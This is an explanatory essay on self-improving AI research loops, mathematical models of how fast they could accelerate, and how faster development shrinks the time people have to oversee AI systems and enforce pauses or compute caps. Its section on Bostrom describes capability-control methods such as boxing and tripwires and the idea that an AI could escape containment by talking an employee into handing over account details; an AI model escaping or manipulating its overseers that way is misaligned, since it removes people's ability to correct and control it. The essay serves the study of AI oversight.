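# Self-improving AI, the time left for human oversight, and whether pauses still work

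## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own AI systems for a large and growing share of the work of building the next ones. A better system can do more of that work, which helps to produce a still better system. This is a self-improvement loop: AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more, and people may still take part. Many researchers, and some leaders of the companies themselves, draw a conclusion from the loop about when to act. In its plainest form their claim runs:

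1. AI speeds up the development of AI.
2. The time people need to respond to a problem does not shrink as fast.
3. People must therefore set limits on AI capability early, since later limits may come too late.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give a full recent version of the claim in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group includes the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. They describe the speed-up as growth in a workforce. AI systems that can do research and development (R&D) act as extra staff. As the systems get better and cheaper to run, the staff grows, and the larger staff builds better systems. Much depends on compute, the hardware and running time used to train and operate AI systems. The group estimates that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running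 costs, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies now employ.

Software matters most in the short run because better chips take years to manufacture and install, whereas a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately. Much of the software gain comes from algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more capability from the same compute. Chan and colleagues also list factors that slow the loop: good ideas get harder to find, compute and data run short, some tasks resist automation, and training runs can take a long time.

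AI R&D acceleration is how many times faster AI development runs than it would without help from AI. At an acceleration of two, a year's progress takes six months. Acceleration is different from the output of individual employees, who may write several times as much code without the company's models improving several times as fast. A doubling time is how long a chosen measure of AI capability takes to double. It means little unless the measure is specified, because the length of task a system can finish and the efficiency of its training may double at different rates.

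Response time is the time people need to detect a problem, assess it, decide on a measure and put it into force. The oversight window runs from the first usable sign of a problem to the point at which people can no longer correct it. The claim compares the two. Suppose a regulator needs nine months to respond, and at the ordinary pace of development the first warning sign appears a year before the problem becomes impossible to correct. The regulator has three months to spare. If development goes twice as fast, the window shrinks to six months, and a regulator that still needs nine months will be three months late.

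Response time can shrink too, since AI may speed up safety research and the work of governments. Chan and colleagues grant that computer security might keep pace with AI-driven attacks, because attack and defence both run largely on computers. They are less hopeful about biology, where a virus spreads by itself but people must make a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

The call for early limits also assumes that people could not set or enforce them afterwards. "Early" can mean that a limit is in force now, or that people design it now and activate it when the evidence justifies it. Chan and colleagues mostly want this second kind of preparation. A limit in force now has drawbacks even if the speed-up never comes. A prepared limit has fewer drawbacks, but it depends on someone noticing the trigger in time, and the claim gives reason to doubt that people could.

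### How companies build a frontier model, and where AI does the work

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Work on a new one starts with research ideas, such as a different neural network layout or a new mix of training data. Researchers try the ideas in small experiments and extrapolate from the results, because a full-size run costs too much to use as a test. Engineers write the code that prepares the data, runs the experiments and spreads the training over thousands of chips.

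Training then starts with pre-training, in which the network learns to predict enormous quantities of text and other data. This can take three months or more. In post-training, developers adjust the model further, for instance by rewarding it for correct answers and completed tasks. Testers measure what the finished model can do and look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Companies usually release the model to their own staff first and to customers later. The loop closes as soon as employees use the new model to help build its successor, which can happen before anyone outside the company knows the model exists.

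AI now contributes to nearly every stage, and most of all to coding. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that, as of May, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. Claude also matches or beats skilled people at carrying out experiments that someone else has specified, and it helps keep training running. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation, and it traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days. OpenAI uses AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in training, evaluating and securing future models, according to a statement that Chan and colleagues quote.

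People still make most of the choices about which goals to pursue, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Favaro and Clark describe large gaps in Claude's judgement on these questions. AI systems also still fail at some engineering. GPT-6, for example, could not complete some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that take experienced researchers hours or days. Human response time is already failing to keep up on a small scale. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads proposed code changes, and human review has become a bottleneck because Claude produces code faster than people can read it.

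People disagree about how much the automated part matters. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that developers train models heavily on tasks a computer can mark right or wrong, such as coding. Choosing which hypothesis to test, or recognising that a line of research has failed, is much harder to mark, and he sees no reason to expect progress on the first kind of task to carry over to the second. Favaro and Clark reply to this sort of objection that breakthroughs arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If they are right, AI could speed up development a good deal while its research judgement stayed poor. But their own evidence fits Salvaggio's pattern, because Claude does best when someone has already set the goal and the way to score it.

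### Three things that go by the name of self-improvement

Much confusion in this debate comes from using "self-improving AI" to describe different situations. In the most familiar one, human researchers use AI as a tool. A person picks the problem, the system writes code or runs experiments, and a person judges the result. This can produce a self-improvement loop, possibly a fast one, that involves people throughout.

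In the strict sense, recursive self-improvement means that an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic uses the term this way, and adds that the company has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable. Others use the term more loosely. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to everything from cases where people do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it. This looser usage suits his mathematics but causes trouble in policy arguments, where people then treat a figure for how much code AI writes as evidence that AI can build its successor alone.

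A deployed system that changes itself while in use is a separate case from training a new model. An AI agent might keep notes that it reads in later sessions, or rewrite the program through which it uses its tools, while the underlying network can stay unchanged. Such changes may still matter for safety, since tests before release cannot cover what the system alters afterwards. Their effects are usually narrower, though, because better notes for one agent do not by themselves make the next frontier model more capable. Ord's definition covers both the building of an entirely new system and a related case, in which an AI system improves its own files.

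The claim does not depend on the strict form. Development can outrun the institutions that oversee it even if people still set the direction and AI does most of the rest, a division of work that Anthropic considers likely in the near future. The strict form adds a further danger, since people who no longer take part in the work may lose the chances and expertise they need to find faults in it. Sceptics tend to question the strict form. After Anthropic published its piece, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote of a "hype train" that all the big companies were boarding, and Scientific American reported the suspicion that such warnings also serve as business strategy. That suspicion is a reason to examine a company's figures closely, but it does not settle whether the loop exists.

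### Good's explosion and Bostrom's two kinds of control

The idea predates the AI industry. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, wrote in his 1959 report *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that a good enough machine could design an even better one and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought the outcome might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

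The better-known statement is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Ord spells out the repetition the argument relies on, in which one system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at building than the one before.

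Good's intelligence explosion starts only after a machine has overtaken people at everything, while the present claim starts sooner, with systems that do part of the work and do it unevenly. Good's paper opens by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he was not asking anyone to slow down. A writer for Gizmodo noted that people who quote the paper's famous passage usually leave out this opening and the condition Good set for calling the machine humanity's last necessary invention, which is that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

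In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divides methods of controlling AI into two kinds. Capability control limits what a system can do, and motivation selection shapes what it aims at. *Superintelligence 13*, part of an online reading guide to the book, lists the main forms of capability control: restricting a system's contact with the outside world ("boxing"), arranging incentives so that it benefits from cooperating, limiting its abilities or information ("stunting"), and setting tripwires that shut it down if it crosses a predefined limit.

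Bostrom regarded capability control as a short-term measure; at some point, as *Superintelligence 20* summarises his view, people will want to choose an AI system's motives. His reason is that containment relies on human ingenuity to hold something better at finding flaws. In his TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* he pointed out that human hackers find bugs in secure software all the time, so nobody should be confident that a superintelligent system would not. Unplugging the network cable helps little if someone can talk an employee into handing over the account details. "Sooner or later, it will out," he concluded. Stunting a system enough to make it safe may also make it too weak to be useful. The reading guide adds that a carefully restrained system may lose out to an unrestrained one from a less careful developer.

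Even a temporary measure can have a deadline for being put in place. In a discussion of the book for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, John Danaher explains that Bostrom wanted either kind of method in place before superintelligence arrives, because such a system might then hold a decisive advantage over people. Those who argue for early limits use the same reasoning and add that the loop brings the deadline closer.

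A pause extends capability control from a single system to a company or a whole industry. It has the same weakness, which is that its value depends on how people use the time it provides. Bostrom now favours a short pause late in development. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he weighs the risk of catastrophe against the lives that advanced AI might save, counting only people already alive. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability on all kinds of tasks, and then pause briefly before full deployment. Someone who also counts future generations could accept his view of containment and still want to pause much sooner.

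### The measures on offer

A pause is a temporary halt to specified AI development work. Proposals for pauses and related limits come in five main forms:

- One company stopping alone: a single developer halts specified work while its rivals carry on.
- Coordinated pause: several leading developers, in more than one country, halt the same work under the same conditions.
- Conditional pause: the parties agree on a halt in advance, and it starts when a stated trigger occurs.
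- Compute cap: a rule sets a ceiling on the computation that may go into training or running a model.
- Speed limit: development continues, but a rule caps its rate or the share of it that proceeds without people.

These can overlap. A coordinated pause may be conditional, and a compute cap may serve as a speed limit if it rises on a schedule. Ord mentions a cap on how much capability can increase per month, which would require the parties to agree first on how to measure capability. Chan and colleagues suggest a narrower option to pause particular AI R&D workloads in a data centre while its other work continues.

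Stopping alone is the only measure on the list that a company could take immediately without anyone's agreement, but Anthropic expects it to accomplish much less than a coordinated halt and mainly to change who is in front. Coordination depends on verification, which means checking, to a standard that rivals accept, that others have stopped or slowed. Favaro and Clark consider training runs far easier to hide than missile silos. They also want any credible pause to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

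If chips and methods accumulate while AI development is paused, a developer may be able to use them all at once when the pause ends, and capability may jump. This stockpile is called an overhang. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay in favour of being able to slow AI down, lists it among the possible drawbacks of a pause, because society would not have adapted to the accumulated progress before the jump.

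## Mathematical models of how fast the loop could run

How fast a self-improvement loop runs depends on whether better AI speeds up research more than the growing scarcity of easy ideas slows it down. Economists studied this balance in other industries long before anyone could automate AI research. Most recent models of the loop adapt an equation the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

### The growth equation

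Let A be the level of AI software, for instance the amount of useful work a company gets from each unit of compute. Let R be research effort, which one can picture as the number of researchers at work. The equation gives the rate at which A rises over time:

dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · R^λ

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, the rate less than doubles, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the same team adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. Chan and colleagues point out that in computer hardware, agriculture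 and drug development, it has taken more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress.

Now suppose AI does all the research. The company has a fixed stock of compute and runs as many automated researchers on it as will fit. If the software becomes twice as efficient, twice as many fit, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with a multiple of A and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the software, with a new constant c:

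growth rate = c · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth accelerates as the software improves. If the two are equal, growth is steady, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. Researchers call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r. It is the number of times the software doubles when the total research done so far doubles once. When r exceeds 1, growth accelerates because each round of research produces more than enough new automated labour to carry out the next round.

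The table shows how much difference r makes when β is 1 and the first doubling of A takes six months. Both values are illustrative rather than measured.

| λ | 1st doubling (months) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total for four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 9.1 | about 30 |
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 24 |
| 1.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | about 15 |

In the last row, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. The fifth takes a month and a half, the sixth about a month, and the whole infinite series about 20 months. In the equation, A passes every finite level by then, which mathematicians call a singularity. No physical process can do this, so the equation must stop describing reality before then. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes A would literally become infinite. The claim is only that the curve might fit well over a wide range of A before something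 stops the growth, just as exponential growth describes an animal population well until it gets overcrowded.

The ratio r determines whether progress speeds up, but how quickly it does so depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 1 and β is two thirds, r is again 1.5, but the doubling times add up to 29 months instead of 20, so an estimate of r alone is not enough to predict a date.

Chan and colleagues work a similar example with estimates from past AI research. They take λ as 1.40 and β as 1.01, and start from evidence that software improvements double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the last, and after roughly 17 months progress is ten times as fast as today. The formula reaches its singularity less than two months later, so it may no longer hold when it gives the tenfold figure. The 17 months begin only once AI has fully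 taken over AI research, and the calculation leaves out shortages of compute and data.

### What past progress implies about r

Researchers estimate r from two growth rates. If software has improved and research effort has grown at steady percentage rates, the equation implies that r is the rate for software divided by the rate for research effort. For example, if software improved threefold every year and research effort also tripled, r would be 1.

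Forethought, a research group, popularised this approach in 2025. In one of its reports, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put r between 1 and 4. In another, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used progress in computer vision to estimate r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists these alongside other estimates: 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Most of the ranges include values above and below 1, so the historical record is consistent with either a loop that accelerates or one that fades.

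The estimates may be too high. Compute grew rapidly over the same years, and some of the progress that researchers attribute to better methods may have depended on it. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. If so, r would be lower than the historical estimates when compute is fixed. However, most estimates count only pre-training and ignore gains from post-training and better tools, which biases them downward. Research effort is also hard to measure, and one set of estimates uses the number of people who published papers in a field. Chan and colleagues discuss these problems and add that economists have tested the equation on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

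It is also unclear what A should stand for. When A measures efficiency, as in the derivation above, a rise in A brings more automated researchers of the same quality. Ord says this describes a "labour explosion" rather than an actual intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also do research to make themselves more intelligent. Tadepalli objects that such a model lets quantity substitute for quality, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is wrong, counting automated researchers could overstate what a huge number of mediocre ones would achieve, or understate the effect of a modest gain in quality.

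### Fixed compute for experiments

The standard equation treats research effort as a single quantity, but AI researchers need compute to test their ideas, and the number of automated researchers can grow far faster than the supply of chips. By one estimate, OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research compute on final training runs for public models and the rest on experiments and other training.

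A small example shows how this caps the speed-up. Let L be research labour and K the compute for experiments, both set to 1 today, and suppose that research effort follows

R = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/K)

If AI multiplies labour by 10 while compute stays the same, research effort rises to only 1.8 times its original level. Multiplying labour by 100 raises it to 1.98 times, and no amount of labour can more than double it. If λ is 1, software therefore never improves more than twice as fast as before. Even that gain would fade if β is 1. With research effort held near twice its original level, the software would gain the same amount each month, so each doubling would take twice as long as the last.

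The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 0.5 in the formula above. Any value below 1 puts a ceiling on what extra labour can achieve, while a value of 1 or above does not. At zero, research effort equals the smaller of L and K, and extra automated researchers achieve nothing.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, labour easily replaces compute, and in the other it cannot replace compute at all. Much depends on how large experiments have to be. More efficient software lets a company run more experiments of a given size on the same chips. But if experiments are informative only when they grow along with the frontier model, the company has to use the efficiency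 gain to make them larger and cannot run more of them than before. Chan and colleagues read the limited data as ruling out a software-driven explosion in that case. They also note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and might learn to extrapolate more.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in which new methods help only if there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, if compute stops growing, capability levels off however good the methods become. They also give a reason to doubt that the limit is this strict. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing, and a company with fixed compute would have good reason to look for methods that suit small ones. Past data cannot settle this, because no frontier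 company has had to work under such a limit for long.

Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers work around this limit by training models on their own attempts, which a computer can check. This method suits AI research better than biology, where experimental feedback is slower and more expensive.

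### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

People can hold up the loop in the same way as chips if some research tasks still need them. In Tadepalli's model, AI can do a share α (alpha) of the tasks and people must do the rest. However much automated labour is available, research output cannot exceed

L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L now counts only the human staff and σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. Automating half the tasks then raises output at most about sixfold, and automating nine tenths raises it at most about 370-fold. The ceiling rises this steeply because people move to the tasks that remain. Chips for experiments offer no such relief, because automating more tasks does not free up any.

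Reaching that ceiling also takes compute. When AI takes on more kinds of task, the company has to spread the same compute over all of them, so it gains no automated researchers. Tadepalli therefore finds that progress can keep accelerating with fixed compute and staff only if the share of tasks that need people shrinks fast enough and the compute needed to run AI also falls fast enough. Quick progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other.

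To estimate how fast the human share is shrinking, Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's test, Tadepalli infers that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Tadepalli then removes the part of the trend that came from more compute and gets a return of 3.45, where anything above 1 is enough. The figure relies heavily on 96 test tasks to represent the work of a whole research company, and many research tasks have no timed test.

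The return for running costs is only 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs from across the published ranges, progress kept accelerating in 49% of the runs. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability, because it reflects how wide the published ranges are. The finding that running costs were the tighter limit in 80% of the runs is more robust. Knowing their true rate of improvement would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with only 24% for all the other inputs together. Existing estimates of that rate range from a gain of about 9% a year to one of more than threefold.

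In the model, lowering the return on efficiency by about 6% from the central estimate would prevent runaway growth, so a policy to slow efficiency gains might need to slow them only slightly. But the range around that estimate is so wide that the reduction needed could be zero or more than half. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so it shows what automated labour could do if labour were the only constraint.

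*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, by METR researchers Cunningham and Shetty (2026), proposes a simpler model. It compares an AI agent to a robot in an orchard that picks every apple within its reach. Sending in more robots, or leaving them there longer, soon stops helping because the remaining apples are too high. In a METR test where agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements. If this is typical, each new model would bring a burst of progress that dies down until a more capable one arrives. The pace would then depend on how quickly new models become able to find harder improvements, which the number of automated researchers does not measure.

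### How strong the loop was in mid-2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating, without assuming that AI does all the research. Their paper, first released in July 2026, treats the loop as a chain. Better methods raise AI capability, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better methods. For each link they use an elasticity, the percentage rise in one quantity that follows from a 1% rise in another. Progress speeds up without any growth in human staff or compute if the elasticities multiply to more than 1:

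returns to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

They set the returns to research at 1, because training efficiency and research inputs both appear to have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On past trends, doubling either compute or efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They had almost no evidence on how much greater capability increases research effort, so they calculated the increase needed for the loop to sustain itself. Each additional point must raise research effort by about 15%. At that rate, 4.5 points roughly double research effort, which is just enough to double efficiency again.

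Cunningham and colleagues then compare this threshold with a rough estimate of the actual productivity gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but also that the gain per point has been rising.

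Both qualifications are large relative to the gap between the 9% average and the 15% threshold. If the gain per point had risen linearly from zero to produce the same fourfold total, its latest value would be about 17%, already above the threshold. But engineers' productivity is only one input to research effort. One estimate the paper uses puts salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model, and counting only that share lowers the average to about 3% a point.

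The threshold also depends on how fast methods improve. Published estimates range from 1.5-fold a year, for small training runs, to tenfold a year, for the whole development process. In the paper's formula, tenfold lowers the threshold to about 7% and 1.5-fold raises it to about 42%. The conclusion that the loop was still too weak in mid-2026 therefore depends on choosing an estimate near the middle of the range. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, called the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

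The acceleration might also be partial. Suppose a training process has two necessary steps and AI can speed up only one. Once that step takes almost no time, improving it further hardly helps, and progress stalls because the other step is no faster. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They think AI is more likely to accelerate first at narrow tasks that are easy to check, such as optimising algorithms, than at everything of economic value. A narrow acceleration would still reduce the time for oversight in areas such as software, but leave more time in others.

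More capable AI also earns revenue that buys more chips, which creates another loop. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their calibration because they expect it to work more slowly. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes it, along with the benefits that research in one industry brings to others. In a simple simulation with fully automated software research and only 5% automation elsewhere, their model reaches a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. These wider loops could sustain an acceleration that fixed compute would otherwise stop, but they involve factories and investors, which gives outsiders more time to see what is happening.

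### How long each round takes

The equations so far treat the loop as continuous, assuming that every small improvement contributes to research immediately. In practice, improvement comes in steps, because a company has to finish one model before that model can help build the next. Ord calls the time for one round the generation time and argues that it largely determines how explosive the process can become.

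Suppose, in the earlier example with λ at 1.5, that the automated researchers improve only when the company finishes a new model, once every three months. Four doublings then take nearly 21 months instead of 15. When the continuous version reaches infinity, the software in the stepwise version has reached only about 16 times its starting level. After 30 months it is at about 400 times and still speeding up. Each new model now brings a fourfold gain, so the software doubles about every six weeks, although new models still arrive every three months. For people trying to keep up with it, the two versions differ less in practice than they do mathematically.

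Ord proves in general that capability can pass every finite level by some date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before that date, so the generation time must fall towards zero quickly enough. If the first round takes two years and every later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit within four years. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop of this kind, in which faster computers design still faster ones. If the generation time has a minimum, no gain per round, however large, can produce a singularity.

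A minimum time per round seems very likely. A training run takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. An agent can take only seconds to rewrite the program that runs it, but Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else about the system changes. Companies can shorten the longer rounds by improving an existing model through post-training instead of training a new one, and more efficient training would also help. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how much time either can save.

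Ord finds a sequence of phases plausible. Growth starts exponential, at the pace human researchers set. As AI takes over the work, rounds get shorter and the growth rate itself rises. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, provided each round still improves the software by a similar percentage. Eventually growth levels off as the system reaches some limit of its algorithms, chips or data. Ord does not estimate the second exponential rate or how long any phase would last. He stresses that the process could be dangerous even without a singularity, since a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of ordinary progress into each year.

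### What the two papers disagree about

Ord agrees with Cunningham and colleagues that AI progress could speed up sharply, and that a speed-up seen today may not last. They disagree about how much one can learn from the loop's current strength. Cunningham and colleagues say that estimating that strength, tracking it and projecting when it will pass 1 is arguably the most important measurement anyone could make. Ord counts a value above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, because whether one happens depends on how the loop behaves over its whole course, and a measurement covers only a short stretch of it. Returns could later strengthen or weaken. He also warns that outcomes near the borderline depend on small differences that the available measures of capability are too noisy to detect.

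They disagree partly because they ask different questions. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress is accelerating by itself, which their threshold addresses. Ord asks how extreme the acceleration could become, which no threshold of this kind can show, because their equations contain no generation time. The first answer is more useful to a regulator in the near term, since any acceleration shrinks the oversight window, whether or not it leads to a singularity. The second helps in judging how much worse things could get afterwards.

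Measuring generation time would decide between the continuous equations and Ord's sequence of phases. For each new model, a company could record when it began to contribute to research, when its successor did, and how much the successor added to research effort. If the interval keeps shrinking as the software improves, the continuous equations remain a good guide, and a loop that passes the threshold could run very far. If the interval levels off at two or three months while the gains continue, Ord's phases fit better, and regulators could at least count on a minimum time between models. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for post-training on tasks that a computer can mark.

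Generation times alone would not show whether the loop has passed the threshold. That also requires an estimate of how much research effort a more capable model adds. To get one, Cunningham and colleagues would like a company to run a randomised trial in which some staff get the newer model and others keep the old one. A cheaper step would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would also help show whether compute for experiments is the bottleneck. When the paper appeared, there was almost no public data on how much the leading companies spend on running AI systems as researchers.

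## Why faster development leaves overseers less time

Faster AI development can weaken oversight in four ways. Each step of capability takes fewer days. Human review becomes the slowest part of the work, which gives companies a reason to cut it. People understand less about systems they did not build. Companies end up protecting new models with safeguards they designed for older ones. Only the loss of time follows from speed alone. The other three effects also depend on how a company organises its work, so it could limit them while still moving quickly, though with some trade-offs.

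### Fewer days for each step of capability

Suppose it takes people two weeks to detect a problem, four to assess it, six to decide on a measure and four to enforce it. These figures are illustrative. They add up to 16 weeks, or about 3.7 months. If the response takes that long at any pace of development, a measure of AI capability grows in the meantime as follows:

| Doubling time | Doublings before the measure binds | Growth by then |
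|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.9 | 1.9-fold |
| 2 months | 1.8 | 3.6-fold |
| 1 month | 3.7 | 13-fold |

The top row is close to the recent trend in METR's time horizons, which used to double only about every seven months, according to Anthropic. At that row's rate, if a system could manage 12-hour tasks when the problem arose, its successors would manage tasks of about 23 hours by the time a limit took effect. With a doubling time of one month, the figure would be about 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks. The people who wrote the limit would have studied a much weaker system than the one it applied to.

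An independent monitoring group found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in November 2026 as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). If its AI's capabilities also improved twice as fast, the company would have moved down one row of the table in a year. With the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues consider possible after full automation, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks, and about three years of such progress would happen during a 16-week response.

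The table shows growth in capability, which is different from growth in danger. A single doubling matters a great deal if it gives a model a new harmful ability, but may matter little otherwise.

### Review becomes the slowest step

In computing, Amdahl's law describes what happens when only part of a process gets faster. If a share p of the work becomes N times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole process speeds up by

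1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

However large N becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), because the unchanged part still takes as long as before.

Anthropic cites Amdahl's law to explain why human code review has become a bottleneck there. Suppose a code change used to take ten hours, eight to write and two to review. If AI makes the writing eight times as fast, the change takes three hours, which is 3.3 times as fast. Review's share of the time rises from a fifth to two thirds. Even if the writing took no time, the two hours of review would keep the process from being more than five times as fast as before.

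The same arithmetic puts pressure on competing companies to cut review. In the example, writing faster still can save at most one more hour. Halving the review would also save an hour, and it requires no technical progress.

At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this overstates the gain in productivity, but it is a fair measure of how much code there is to read. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' changes in 2024 would now need eight hours a day to read the same share of them.

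Anthropic ran its Claude-based automated reviewer over past code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai incidents. This is a real gain, because the existing checks had missed those bugs. But the test did not measure how many faults people catch that Claude would miss, and a company would need to know that before it stopped using human reviewers. Claude may also overlook the same kinds of mistakes when it reviews code as when it writes it.

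People could keep up if AI made fewer mistakes as it produced more work. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) calculates how often a person must check a long task so that the work between checks is at least 80% likely to be free of errors. If 99% of steps succeed, the person has to check about every 22 steps. If the volume of work rises eightfold, the error rate must fall about eightfold to keep the number of checks the same. Claude's error rate seems to be falling. On the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic, its success rate rose from 26% to 76% in six months, so its failure rate fell by about two thirds. However, a Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded.

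### People know less about systems they did not build

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. A company can keep the procedures for control while losing the understanding. Researchers who hand their work to AI may lose the detailed knowledge of the code that they need to spot errors. AI research may also rely on mathematics that is new to them. A company that needs fewer researchers will also have fewer people to check the work.

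A person can still sign off on the result, but Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that approval becomes largely a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and some way to change the outcome.

Some Anthropic staff already describe losing touch with their work. One had not written any code for about five months. Another spoke of days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." The company chose which remarks to publish, so these examples illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

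Responding also takes longer when staff no longer understand the system. If assessment takes eight weeks because nobody on the staff knows the code, the full response takes 20 weeks instead of 16. If capability doubles every month, it grows 24-fold before the measure takes effect, rather than 13-fold.

The loss may be tolerable. Most programmers cannot follow the machine instructions their code becomes, yet they build more complex programs than earlier programmers who wrote those instructions by hand. This works because the translation software rarely makes mistakes, which is not yet true of AI systems that do research. AI systems also leave extensive logs of their work, and companies can monitor them continuously in a way human staff would not accept. A company may therefore have better records of an AI-run project than of a human-run one, though the records only help if a person or a reliable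 tool can interpret them in time.

### Safeguards from the previous generation

Suppose a safety team needs three months to test a new model and adapt its safeguards. If the company releases a model every six months, each one has its own safeguards for the last three months before its successor arrives. If it releases one every two months, the next model is in use before the team finishes, so the company's newest model always relies on safeguards designed for an older one. The company can avoid this by holding each model back until its safeguards are ready, but then it gives up some of the speed.

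Some safeguards remain effective as models improve. For example, a model without internet access doesn't need a new rule just because it writes better code, provided the barrier still holds. Safeguards that depend on evidence about how models behave are most at risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe hidden misalignment, meaning aims that conflict with what the developers intended, is unlikely in its current models, partly based on experience with earlier ones. The report also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Even without a sudden change, faster development weakens this evidence because the company has less time to observe each model before replacing it.

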